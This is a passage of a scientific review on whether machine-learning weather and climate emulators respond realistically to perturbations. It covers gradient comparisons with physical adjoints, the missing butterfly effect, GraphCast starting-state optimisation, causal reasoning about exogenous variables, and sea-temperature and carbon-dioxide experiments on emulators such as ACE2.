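Here ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all grid points, and ⟨ĝ, g⟩ is the sum of the products of the two fields, point by point. The relative error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a field of zeros. The cosine similarity ignores overall size and compares only the patterns. It is 1 if they agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The averages over the test trajectories were approximately:

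| Network | Rank as a forecaster | Cosine similarity | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | 2 |

The second-best forecaster thus matched the adjoint no better than the worst one. The adjoint has a continuous band, mostly of one sign, while the Swin Transformer's sensitivities form scattered patches of both signs. On average, a field of zeros would be closer to the adjoint than the sensitivities of three of the four networks. With a cosine similarity of 0.3, the right overall scaling would reduce the relative error to 0.95. An error near 2 therefore suggests that FNO and the Swin Transformer, as well as getting the pattern wrong, exaggerate the sensitivities by a factor of roughly two.

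Gradients describe the response to extremely small perturbations, so the mismatch might have disappeared for larger ones. To check, the researchers applied the same finite perturbations to the simulator and to each network. The adjoint predicted the simulator's response well except for the largest perturbations, so nonlinear effects were mostly minor. Each network's gradients also closely predicted that network's own response. But the networks' responses differed from the simulator's by much more than nonlinearity could explain. IFactFormer-RB again did best, followed by AFNO, FNO and the Swin Transformer. Although the Swin Transformer forecasts well, it would give poor estimates of how uncertainty about the starting state spreads.

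The separation between the networks persisted for other target regions and longer lead times. Chen and colleagues suspect it arises because shifting windows break up long-range connections and Fourier methods blur local ones, but the networks also differ in size and in the smoothness of their activation functions, and no experiment has isolated these factors. The best forecaster also had the best sensitivities, so forecast skill may still be a useful guide, but four networks are too few to show how often the two go together.

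### El Niño forecasts without a reference

Most real systems have no matched adjoint, so Chen and colleagues tried three substitute tests on CTEFNet, a network that forecasts El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. CTEFNet takes twelve months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields and predicts the Niño 3.4 index, which measures how much warmer than usual the central and eastern equatorial Pacific is, for the next 24 months. Its forecasts are useful up to 20 months ahead. The researchers computed how sensitive the predicted index was to earlier sea temperatures and winds, and averaged the result over 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021.

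They first tested whether the pattern was stable from event to event. They kept only the grid points where the average differed significantly from zero, then left out one event at a time, including the very strong ones of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16. The main structures remained, so the pattern does not depend on a single unusual event. However, a network that makes the same mistake before every El Niño would also pass this test.

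The second test compared the gradients with the network's response to finite changes. The researchers altered sea temperature and wind in the eastern tropical Pacific, the tropical North Atlantic and the tropical Indian Ocean, following the anomalies observed in each event. The predicted index changed by almost exactly as much as the gradients implied. This establishes little about the ocean, because in the convection benchmark the Swin Transformer's gradients also predicted the network's responses but were wrong about the fluid.

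Finally, they compared the pattern with what oceanographers know about El Niño. About nine months ahead, the forecast index rises with warmth in the eastern Pacific and with westerly winds over the tropical Pacific. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water flow east. The index also rises with cooling in the tropical North Atlantic, which other studies have linked to weaker Pacific trade winds.

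This comparison is the only one of the three tests that uses knowledge from outside the network. But CTEFNet learned from simulations by 18 climate models, in which Atlantic cooling may accompany a developing El Niño for several reasons. A network that used the cooling merely as a warning sign could show the same sensitivity. The comparison would also count a real dependency as an error if nobody had known about it before the network found it. Chen and colleagues describe their result as consistent with established dynamics, not as direct validation.

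### Classical experiments on Pangu-Weather

Early evidence from weather models was encouraging. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Huawei's network Pangu-Weather with four experiments whose outcomes meteorologists know from theory and observation. The network had been trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model.

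They disturbed the average weather of a season, x̄, rather than the weather of a particular day. Left alone, the network N would drift away from this average, so they subtracted the drift at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Without a disturbance and with f = 0, the state stays at x̄ forever. Everything that moves is therefore a response to the change the researchers made, either to the starting state or through the constant push f. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training forbids it. In all four experiments, the disturbance instead spread outwards in a realistic way:

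- They heated the air over the tropical western Pacific and its surroundings by 0.1 degrees a day. Winds converged near the heating as theory predicts, and over 20 days a train of high- and low-pressure anomalies spread into the middle latitudes.
- They placed a trough of low pressure, several kilometres up, at the western end of the North Pacific storm track in winter. Surface storms with fronts developed within days, and smaller storms resembling polar lows formed behind them. With summer conditions, the storms were much weaker.
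- They lowered the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 100 metres in one place, without changing the wind. After an hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. By the sixth hour, the wind had turned until it blew almost along the height contours, as the Earth's rotation requires.
- They added weak low-pressure systems to the subtropical Atlantic in late summer. Those deeper than about 5 hPa grew into hurricanes, and shallower ones did not. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, a storm that had previously intensified decayed.

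These average states are smoother than any weather in the training data, so the network could not simply have replayed a sequence from it. But the comparison with theory was mostly qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the four experiments subjectively and did not run them in a physics-based model. A response can look right on a map but be too strong or too weak, and the convection networks' responses differed from their reference in both size and pattern.

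### Comparing weather models with physical adjoints

Baño-Medina and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025, for the storm Xynthia, which struck western Europe in February 2010. Higgs and colleagues report that Baño-Medina's team computed the sensitivity of the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay twice, once by backpropagation through a neural weather model and once with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model. In both calculations, the main driver of the storm's growth was the same narrow filament of moisture. The maps for water vapour, temperature and north–south wind had similar shapes, although the network's were smoother. This agreement is good evidence, but it covers only one storm and one network. Perkan and colleagues also found that the errors of their model ConvCastNet depended on weather upstream, as they should, but they mention that the temperature forecasts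 of another group's earlier network depended on regions too far away to matter.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) reported less favourable results in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. Data assimilation combines observations with a model to estimate the current weather, and one common method relies on the model's adjoint. The researchers tested GraphCast and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with neural networks, against the physics-based model MPAS-A. They first confirmed that they had computed GraphCast's gradients correctly by checking that a forward and a backward calculation, which should give the same number, agreed to 15 digits.

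The researchers then changed the wind at one point in the core of a jet stream and used the Jacobian to follow the change forwards for six hours, a calculation known as the tangent-linear model. In MPAS-A, the disturbance moved downstream. GraphCast also produced a downstream response, but a strong signal remained exactly at the original point and extended above and below it.

The backward calculation had similar faults. In MPAS-A, the temperature at the chosen point depended on temperatures upstream six hours earlier, whereas in GraphCast it depended on earlier temperature only at that point. GraphCast's sensitivity to wind was noisy but roughly right. Its sensitivity to humidity had a plausible pattern but was about ten times too strong. NeuralGCM showed sensitivity upstream, but with noise at several heights, which Tian and colleagues trace to its neural components.

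There may be a simple reason the signal stays in place. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that many neural weather models can be understood as predicting the change in the weather and adding it to the current state. Every perturbation then carries over to the next step unless the predicted change cancels it. In ordinary weather, neighbouring points vary together, so training does little to teach the network how a change at a single point should move away.

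The humidity result is harder to interpret because the adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out convection, radiation and other processes too small for its grid, whereas GraphCast's gradients include whatever the network has learned about them. Moisture warms the air when it condenses, so these omissions could explain some of the tenfold difference. The missing upstream sensitivity to temperature counts more against GraphCast, because the physics-based adjoint does include the large-scale motion that produces it.

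### The missing butterfly effect

In everyday language, the butterfly effect means that small changes can have large consequences, which is true even of the map x → 4x(1−x). Meteorologists often mean something stronger, that the smaller a perturbation is, the faster it grows at first. This happens because small eddies evolve much faster than large storms, and errors spread from the small scales to the large ones. As a result, successive improvements in measuring the starting state extend the forecast range by less and less.

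Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks the butterfly effect, and in 2026 that several networks with other architectures also lack it. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why by measuring how quickly the winds in slightly different runs diverged. In a physics-based model, the smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the networks, perturbations grew slowly and exponentially, at a rate independent of their size. These networks are still chaotic, but they lack the fast growth that starts at small scales.

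The researchers suspected that networks miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on a two-scale version of Lorenz 96, a simple model with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and loss function, changing only which variables the data included and how far apart in time the snapshots were. A network trained on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. In a network trained on all the variables at every time step of the simulator, small perturbations grew rapidly, as they do in the real system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

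Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain the trade-off by noting that a network given no data on the fast variables can still learn their average effect on the slow ones, without reproducing the rapid error growth of the fast variables.

Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When the researchers ran each network continuously, the 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days but lacked the butterfly effect. The one-hour network came close to the physics-based model's error growth but was skilful for only 2.0 days. The better forecaster thus responds less realistically, the opposite of what one would expect from the three-step argument. The researchers do not claim that the one-hour network has the real butterfly effect. It produces more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, and its perturbations do not necessarily grow fastest where it rains,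 as they do in physics-based models.

They also trained networks to predict the past. Friction and mixing make this practically impossible with the physical equations, because small errors grow rapidly when the calculation runs backwards. Their ERA5 network still stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future, which shows that it had learned a smoother, more reversible system than the atmosphere.

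Newer weather models produce many possible forecasts from random inputs. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), by a team unconnected with the convection benchmark, examined whether this restores realistic error growth. It compared four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each for the same five days in June 2021. In all four, differences between the forecasts shifted towards larger scales over time, as they should. The clearest test of early growth was at a scale of about 400 kilometres, where the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the physics-based spread. It should have caught up quickly but did not. The other three started with about the full spread, so they had little room to grow. A single starting date is weak evidence, but the result agrees with what Selz and Craig found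 for slightly perturbed runs of Pangu-Weather.

### Physical balances in a severe storm

Another kind of test compares variables within the same forecast, so it needs no perturbation. For example, the thickness of a layer of air between two pressure levels depends closely on its temperature. Away from the ground, large-scale winds blow roughly along the contours of a pressure surface, at a speed set by the surface's slope. Real weather departs from these balances, especially in storms, so the test is whether a network departs from them much more than a physics-based model does.

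*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compares Bris with a physics-based model of the same resolution on the storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. Bris is a network from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute with a grid spacing of 2.5 kilometres over northern Europe. Its average errors were fairly small, but it missed important features of the storm and disturbed several balances far more than the physics-based model did.

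The main cause was fine-scale noise in its output. Noise that hardly changes the value at any point can greatly change the difference between neighbouring points, and the balances depend on such differences. The term 0.001 sin(1000x) has the same effect, but it distorts the response to a nudge rather than slopes in space. The test covers one storm and a version of Bris trained to minimize squared error. Because the output was available only every six hours, the researchers also had to assume that the flow was close to equilibrium.

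### Adjusting GraphCast's starting conditions

The most striking use of a weather model's gradients is an experiment by Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They started GraphCast from ERA5, computed the gradient of its forecast error over the next 14 days with respect to the starting state, and changed the starting state slightly in the direction that reduced the error:

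x_new = x − η dL/dx

Here L is the forecast error and η sets the size of the change. Vonich and Hakim repeated this adjustment many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. In a smaller set of cases, which they optimized over 32 days, forecasts remained useful for almost four weeks. The adjustment uses the weather of the following weeks, so it can't be used to make real forecasts. They took the results as a sign that the atmosphere is predictable well beyond the traditional limit of about two weeks, given an accurate enough starting state.

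That interpretation holds only if the adjustments correct errors in ERA5, but they could also compensate for errors in GraphCast. Suppose the room in the heated house starts 5 degrees above its usual temperature, with ordinary weather outside. The room keeps 0.8 of its deviation at each step, so it is 3.2 degrees too warm after two steps. A faulty model that keeps only 0.75 predicts 2.8 degrees. Starting this model at 5.7 degrees above usual gives the correct 3.2, although the room actually started at 5.

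The adjustments may partly correct real errors in the starting states. They are about as large as typical errors in estimates of the weather, and on average they strengthen the Hadley circulation, which may be too weak in ERA5. But they also contain traces of GraphCast's internal mesh, which cannot come from the atmosphere. Adding only the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by 1–2%, so nearly all of the benefit came from changes specific to each date.

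Vonich and Hakim also considered whether they had found adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an input that exploit a network's quirks. They argue against this partly because the search was stable. Ten times as many repetitions did not appreciably improve the result, and in one case a search from a quite different starting state reached nearly the same result. This stability shows that GraphCast's best starting state is well defined, but it could still differ from the atmosphere's real state.

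A better test is to give the adjusted states to another model, which should also improve if the states are closer to the truth. In an earlier trial on a single heatwave, Pangu-Weather had gained about as much as GraphCast, but over all 732 cases it gained much less. Its largest gain was at four days, when its error fell by 21% on average and GraphCast's fell by 62%. Vonich and Hakim took this as a rough sign that about two thirds of GraphCast's gain came from compensating for its own errors. The true share could be smaller, because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two input times and lacks some of its variables, so it received only part of the adjustment.

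In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim first adjusted GraphCast's weights instead of the starting state, separately for each of 36 dates. They used low-rank adaptation, which changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two much thinner ones. This also cut the ten-day error by 86%, with about 90,000 adjustable numbers compared with 10.8 million for the starting state. When they adjusted both together, they could make almost all of the correction in either the weights or the starting state, and GraphCast's forecasts improved by nearly the same amount. An improved forecast is therefore not enough to tell whether the original error came from the weights or the starting state.

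They then used Pangu-Weather as a referee. At each step, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If it improved only GraphCast's, they changed GraphCast's weights instead. The following figures are reductions in the error of the 500 hPa height over ten days, using the adjusted starting states alone:

| | Without referee | With referee |
|---|---|---|
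| GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |

With the referee, the starting states helped GraphCast much less and Pangu-Weather somewhat more. When Vonich and Hakim also applied the changes to the weights, GraphCast's total improvement was 75%, almost as large as before. So the original adjustments did both things, but on this evidence most of GraphCast's gain came from compensating for its own errors.

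Even the remaining 31% may not be purely a correction of ERA5, because both networks learned from ERA5 and checking one against the other would miss errors they share. The changed weights do not isolate GraphCast's faults either. Without the adjusted starting states, these weights improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse by the fifth, which suggests that they had adapted to those particular states. Only independent observations could show whether the adjusted starting states are closer to the real atmosphere.

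The missing butterfly effect raises a further doubt about the month-long forecasts. After the first few days, errors in the adjusted forecasts doubled only every 5.8 days. If GraphCast, like the networks that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested, lacks the fast growth of small errors, its month-long forecasts are weak evidence of how far ahead anyone could predict the real weather. Vonich and Hakim now question their earlier interpretation, because they cannot tell where a meaningful fit to the weather ends and overfitting begins.

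## Changing exogenous variables

Outside influences on the atmosphere are easier to study than its starting state. Nobody can reset the atmosphere to a slightly different state and watch what follows, but nature already varies many of the outside influences. Sunlight, for example, changes with the hour and the season regardless of the weather, and we have records of what the weather did each time. This is why Camps-Valls and colleagues say that intervening on exogenous variables is equivalent to collecting more data. The equivalence holds only under conditions that are easy to overlook. Climate scientists have tested learned models where these conditions are in doubt, by raising sea temperatures and changing carbon dioxide levels in emulators of the atmosphere.

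### Observing a variable and setting it

Let U be an outside influence and Y an outcome. P(Y | U = u) is the distribution of Y among the recorded cases in which U happened to equal u. P(Y | do(U = u)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets U to u.

The do-notation has an exact meaning in a structural causal model, which has one assignment for each variable:

V_i := f_i(direct causes of V_i, ε_i)

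The noise term ε_i stands for everything the model leaves out, and the noise terms are independent of each other. The operation do(V_k := v) replaces the assignment for V_k with the constant v and leaves the other assignments unchanged. In the heated house, disconnecting the thermostat and fixing the heating at its usual level is do(w := 0).

If U is exogenous, observing and setting give the same answer. To see why, trace the assignments back from Y until only U and other influences remain, and call those other influences N. Then Y = g(U, N) for some function g, and

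P(Y | U = u) = P(g(u, N) | U = u) = P(g(u, N)) = P(Y | do(U = u))

The middle step requires N to be independent of U. Exogeneity guarantees this, since nothing in the system acts on U and no hidden cause links U to the rest. The step fails for the heating w because N then includes the outdoor temperature, and the outdoor air was ten degrees colder than usual at every recorded time step with w = +1.

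In a system that changes over time, U has to be the whole history of the outside influence. Suppose the outdoor air has been one degree warmer than usual for days and the room, with the thermostat running, has settled half a degree above its usual temperature. In this record, T = 0.5 one step after O = 1. But raising O by one degree for a single step, in a room at its usual temperature, gives only T = 0.1. A one-step model avoids mistaking the first value for the effect of a single-step change because the present room temperature is one of its inputs.

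A model can also get the right answer without exogeneity. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) relies on the rule that observing all the direct causes of a variable gives the same distribution of that variable as setting them. The direct causes of the next room temperature are T, O and w, so a model that receives all three could learn the effect of heating even though w depends on the weather. But the rule does not help with combinations of values that never occur, and the thermostat allows only one value of w for each value of O.

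### When an intervention is as good as more data

The reviewers' remark works well for the outdoor temperature. A model that receives T and O learns T(t+1) = 0.8 T(t) + 0.1 O(t). If someone raises O by one degree and keeps it there, the model predicts that the room warms by 0.1 degrees in the first step and by 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 degrees in the long run. An experimenter who could warm the outdoors would measure the same increases in a house with a working thermostat.

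But these are total effects, which include the thermostat's reaction. The direct effect through the walls is twice as large, at 0.2 degrees per step, or one degree in the long run if the heating stays fixed.

Even these total effects depend on exogeneity and on two further conditions. The first is that the training data cover the new value. Suppose the heater can add at most 1.5 degrees per step and the training data contain no weather colder than ten degrees below usual. At O = −20, the thermostat setting requires 2 degrees of heating but the heater adds only 1.5, so a room at its usual temperature cools by 2.5 degrees in one step. The model predicts 2, because the heater never reached its limit in the training data. In the long run, the room ends up 12.5 degrees too cold, while the model predicts 10. With several outside influences, the data have to cover their combinations as well as the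 range of each one.

The other condition is that the laws stay the same. If the owner switches the thermostat off, the model is wrong even for outdoor temperatures that appeared thousands of times in its training data. At O = −10 it still predicts a drop of one degree in the first step, but the room cools by two degrees.

If all the conditions hold, the data already contain the answer, so intervening on the model is a convenient substitute for searching them.

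### A heater that seems to cool the room

Now take a model that receives T and w but not O. With the thermostat running, O = −10w, so the record obeys

T(t+1) = 0.8 T(t) + 0.2 × (−10 w(t)) + w(t) = 0.8 T(t) − w(t)

The model learns this equation and forecasts perfectly. For one extra unit of heating, it predicts that the room will cool by one degree after one step and by five degrees in the long run. In reality, the room would warm by those amounts. The model has correctly learned that extra heating is a sign of cold weather, and a longer record would show the same association.

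Someone could break this link by adding a random amount r(t) to the heating at each step, so that w(t) = −0.1 O(t) + r(t). If the model also receives O, even a small r is enough to identify the true equation in this noise-free house, because a formula that gives heating the coefficient d instead of 1 now makes an error of (d − 1) r(t). Stimulating part of a brain at random times creates the same kind of independent variation.

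If O is still missing from the inputs, the random part, r, has to be large. Suppose the outdoor deviation varies independently from step to step with a standard deviation of ten degrees, so the thermostat's part of w has a standard deviation of 1. If r also has a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting coefficient of w is exactly 0, and the heater seems to do nothing. If r has a standard deviation of 3, the coefficient is 0.8, still below the true value of 1.

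### Warming the sea one patch at a time

Sea surface temperature is a natural exogenous variable to change in a climate model, because many simulations prescribe it from observations and let only the atmosphere evolve. The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, works this way. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version, which divides the atmosphere into eight layers and predicts it in six-hour steps. Its inputs include sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight and carbon dioxide, and it simulates about 1,500 years per day. The paper reports that the emulator reproduced the temperature trends of the past 80 years, but that its responses were not entirely realistic when sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide were changed separately.

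Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, used a version trained on ERA5 to study a quantity that nobody can observe directly. The Earth's energy imbalance is

N = F + R

where F is the forcing from greenhouse gases and other causes, and R is the response of the outgoing radiation to surface temperature, counted as positive when the Earth gains energy. Satellites measure N, but nobody can switch off F to see R alone. In an emulator this is easy. If only the sea temperature changes, F is zero and the whole change in radiation is R.

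The experiment followed a protocol that groups working with physics-based models already use:

1. Run the emulator for 20 years with the same average seasonal cycle of sea temperature every year. This is the control run.
2. Add a smooth bump to the sea temperature in one patch, two degrees warmer at the centre and fading to zero at the edges. Run for 12 years and average the radiation over the last 10.
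3. Repeat with a bump two degrees colder.
4. Do the same for each of 109 overlapping patches, which takes 2,616 simulated years in all.

The results combine into a Green's function, a map of how much R changes per degree of warming at each place. For grid box j it is

G_j = Σ_p T_pj (Δ_p R / ⟨T_p⟩) / Σ_p T_pj

Here T_pj is the warming that patch p causes in box j, ⟨T_p⟩ is the patch's warming averaged over the whole ice-free ocean, and Δ_p R is the change in global radiation compared with the control run. The fraction in brackets is the response per degree of average ocean warming. G_j is the average of these responses over all the patches that touch box j, weighted by how much each one warms the box. For example, if one patch warms the box by 1 degree and has a response of −6, and another warms it by 0.5 degrees and has a response of 0, then G_j = −4. The researchers calculated the map separately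 for warm and cold patches and averaged the two.

If responses add up linearly, the map predicts R for any pattern of sea temperature:

R = Σ_j a_j G_j T_j

where a_j is the box's share of the ice-free ocean and T_j its temperature anomaly. The Green's function thus resembles the response operator, but it describes the eventual effect of a lasting change rather than the course of events after an impulse.

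In ACE2's map, warming the western tropical Pacific made the Earth lose more energy, and warming the subtropical eastern Pacific made it lose less. This is plausible, because physics-based models show the same pattern and the reason for it is well understood. Warm water in the west heats the upper air over a wide area, which makes the air over the eastern ocean more stable and its low clouds more extensive, so they reflect more sunlight. Warm water in the east breaks up the low clouds above it, so they reflect less sunlight.

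But when Van Loon and colleagues applied the map to observed sea temperatures since 1870, R did not show the expected decline. As the planet warms, it should radiate more energy to space, and the Green's functions of physics-based models reflect this. The training data may be partly responsible, since ERA5 does not incorporate satellite measurements of this radiation and gets its trend wrong. ACE2 also failed to reproduce ERA5's yearly radiation when run with historical sea temperatures, even for years it had trained on.

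The method has weaknesses. For most models, including the physics-based ones, R declines when the map is made from warm patches alone and rises when it is made from cold patches alone. An older version of the emulator, ACE-FV3, produced a noisy map with the wrong sign in some regions, yet its historical curve was comparable to the physics-based models' curves. Van Loon and colleagues suspect that its errors cancelled out.

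### Checking the patches against the reference model

Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, removed much of this uncertainty by using a reference model whose responses they could calculate. They trained ACE2 on a 51-year simulation by EAMv3, the US Department of Energy's atmosphere model, and ran the patch experiments in both. ACE2 was about 100 times as fast, taking 2.3 days on one graphics processor for the full set, compared with 331 days for EAMv3 on eight supercomputer nodes.

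The emulator reproduced the regional changes in radiation well for three patches that the researchers examined closely. The global average change is much harder to get right because large regional gains and losses mostly cancel. In these three cases, it was below 0.5 watts per square metre, a few percent of the largest regional changes.

Natural variability also makes the map less certain. Global radiation varies by about 0.2 watts per square metre from year to year, and a full tropical patch raises the average ocean temperature by only 0.016 degrees. Dividing the radiation change by such a small temperature change leaves an uncertainty of about 3 watts per square metre per degree, even after averaging over ten years and combining the warm and cold runs. The uncertainty in the difference between the two models is about 4, so Wu and colleagues counted a discrepancy as significant only if it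 exceeded 8.

Many patches in the low latitudes did exceed it, especially in the tropical eastern Pacific just north of the equator. The pattern correlation between the two maps was 0.53. Unlike the ERA5 version, however, this emulator's Green's function reproduced the historical trend. Wu and colleagues suspect that 51 years of sea temperatures contain too few patterns to determine the response to every patch. Training on the patch simulations themselves would test this, but they had not saved the necessary output. Such training could also require as many simulated years as computing the map directly with EAMv3, which would remove the reason for using an emulator. They do not yet recommend ACE2 trained on the 51-year record as a substitute for a physics-based model.

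The two studies met different conditions. EAMv3 received its sea temperatures from outside and its air could not alter them, so they were exogenous. Its carbon dioxide was also constant, so nothing else in the training data could be mistaken for the cause of the sea's effect. The most likely remaining cause of Wu's errors is coverage. In ERA5, the sea and the air affect each other, and carbon dioxide rises along with the temperature of both. This may be one reason the ERA5 version missed the trend, although the two sets of training data also differ in other ways. Falasca argues that the difficulty of such experiments is a reason to build smaller models, each for a single question.

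### Seas that are warmer everywhere

A harder test is to raise the sea surface temperature everywhere by two or four degrees while leaving carbon dioxide unchanged. In physics-based models, the air over the sea then warms about as much as the water, and the air over land warms more because dry surfaces heat up faster.

Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight models from six groups on this test. All had learned from ERA5, and most of them reproduced the historical climate with smaller errors than the physics-based model included for comparison. In the warmer world, their near-surface temperatures fell into three groups:

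| Response to warmer seas | Models |
|---|---|
| Realistic warming, stronger over land | NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM |
| General warming, no stronger over land | ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen |
| Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land | ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 |

The eighth model is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD. Nobody knows the exact answer, because no such world exists to measure, but it is implausible that warming the sea would cool the land.

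The experiment also differed slightly between models. A map of sea temperature has gaps where there is land, and some groups filled them with a constant that they did not raise when the sea warmed. Their models therefore received a contrast between land and sea that was absent from their training data. This does not explain the results, though, because ArchesWeather had constant fillings and its land did not cool, while ACE2.1 needed no fillings and its land cooled.

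Rainfall predictions were better. In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, Zhang (2025) raised the sea surface temperature by two degrees in ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle. In all three, global rainfall increased by roughly the 3% per degree that physics-based models predict. Zhang explains that today's weather already contains the relevant relations, because warmer air can hold more water vapour and moister air gives more rain in both the present climate and a warmer one. Training data can therefore cover a local relation even if they include no climate as warm as the one in the experiment.

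But the agreement is partly luck, because two errors in rainfall offset each other. In the tropics, heavy rain sets in only above a certain amount of water vapour. This threshold should rise with warming, but in the learned models it generally rose too little, which makes rain too frequent. In the moistest air, however, rainfall increased too little. The radiation response was worse. In cBottle, warming made the Earth gain more energy on balance instead of losing more, so an ocean free to respond would keep warming without limit.

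NeuralGCM did best in Zhang's comparison on land warming and on temperatures in the upper troposphere, perhaps because it still computes large-scale air motion from physical equations. But *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that NeuralGCM's near-surface air warmed by only 0.86 degrees for each degree of sea warming, compared with 1.05 in physics-based models, and that the air around the top of the troposphere cooled in a way that is probably unphysical.

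Uniform warming tests both coverage and sensitivity, so a failure does not show which one caused it. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) uses a milder case, the mid-Holocene climate of about 6,000 years ago. These conditions were absent from the training data but within its range. The ocean emulator captured regional features of the temperature response in the upper ocean.

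### Separating sea temperature from carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide has risen steadily since measurements began, and the sea has warmed along with it, so a network can predict warmer air from either. It can also use the carbon dioxide level as a clock to look up when particular events, such as a strong El Niño, occurred. For this reason, the organizers of AIMIP did not allow carbon dioxide as an input.

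Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, varied one of the two inputs while holding the other fixed. They had trained an earlier version of ACE2 on historical simulations by SHiELD, a physics-based model. When they kept carbon dioxide at its 1979 level and let the sea warm as observed, the emulator's near-surface air warmed by only about 0.3 degrees from 1980 to 2020, much less than in SHiELD. The emulator had learned a response to carbon dioxide that included warming caused by the sea.

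Another version was trained on equilibrium climates with one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. It did well at three times that level. But when the researchers quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly, the emulator's atmosphere jumped almost immediately towards the fully warmed climate, although the sea was still cold. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warms slowly along with the sea, and only the stratosphere changes quickly, cooling by about 7 degrees in two months.

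To separate the two influences, Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine more times, for five years each. The sea warmed by one degree per year in every run, while carbon dioxide changed every 30 days to a new random level:

X(t) = 2^n(t) X₀

Here n(t) is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the recent level, so carbon dioxide ranged from a quarter of that level to 16 times it. The random n(t) has the same purpose as the random heating r(t) in the house. The emulator's training data now included warm seas with little carbon dioxide, cold seas with a lot, and many combinations in between.

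An emulator trained partly on these runs passed the tests that the earlier versions had failed. With seas four degrees warmer, its map of near-surface warming differed from SHiELD's by 0.22 degrees (root mean square). After an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, it reproduced SHiELD's rapid cooling of the stratosphere and slow warming below. A version trained on the same amount of data, 90 simulated years, but without the random runs did clearly worse in the more extreme tests, so the improvement came from the variety of the data rather than its quantity. The new emulator still has unexplained faults. In one of four 1,000-year runs, its stratosphere suddenly dried out in the sixth century of the simulation, and the near-surface air then warmed by 1.6 degrees in about eight years.

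This success partly supports the reviewers' remark, because intervening on carbon dioxide in SHiELD produced the additional data that the emulator lacked. But nobody can change the real atmosphere's carbon dioxide at random every month, and as Clark and colleagues point out, such runs are possible only when the system to be emulated is itself a simulator.

Leaving carbon dioxide out of an emulator trained on the real record prevents the emulator from using it as a proxy for the date, but confounding remains. Henn and colleagues note that a model can still learn effects of carbon dioxide through the accompanying trend in sea temperature, whether or not sea temperature causes them. Leaving out carbon dioxide can also show how much a model relied on it. ACE2 reproduced the historical warming when it received carbon dioxide, but the version without it underestimated the trend.

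Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, tried to make a version of ACE without carbon dioxide as an input less dependent on any single variable. At each training step, they hid up to 20 input variables at random and trained the network to predict the next state from the rest. In the test years from 2015 to 2024, the warming trend was too low by 0.28 degrees per decade in the unmasked model and by 0.18 in the masked one. Masking increased the short-range training error but reduced errors over five-year rollouts. Beucler and colleagues similarly report that the training stage with the smallest short-range error need not have the best climate, and they recommend using long rollouts to choose the stage. Masking can discourage the model from relying on a shortcut, but it adds no new combinations of sea temperature and other influences to the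 record.

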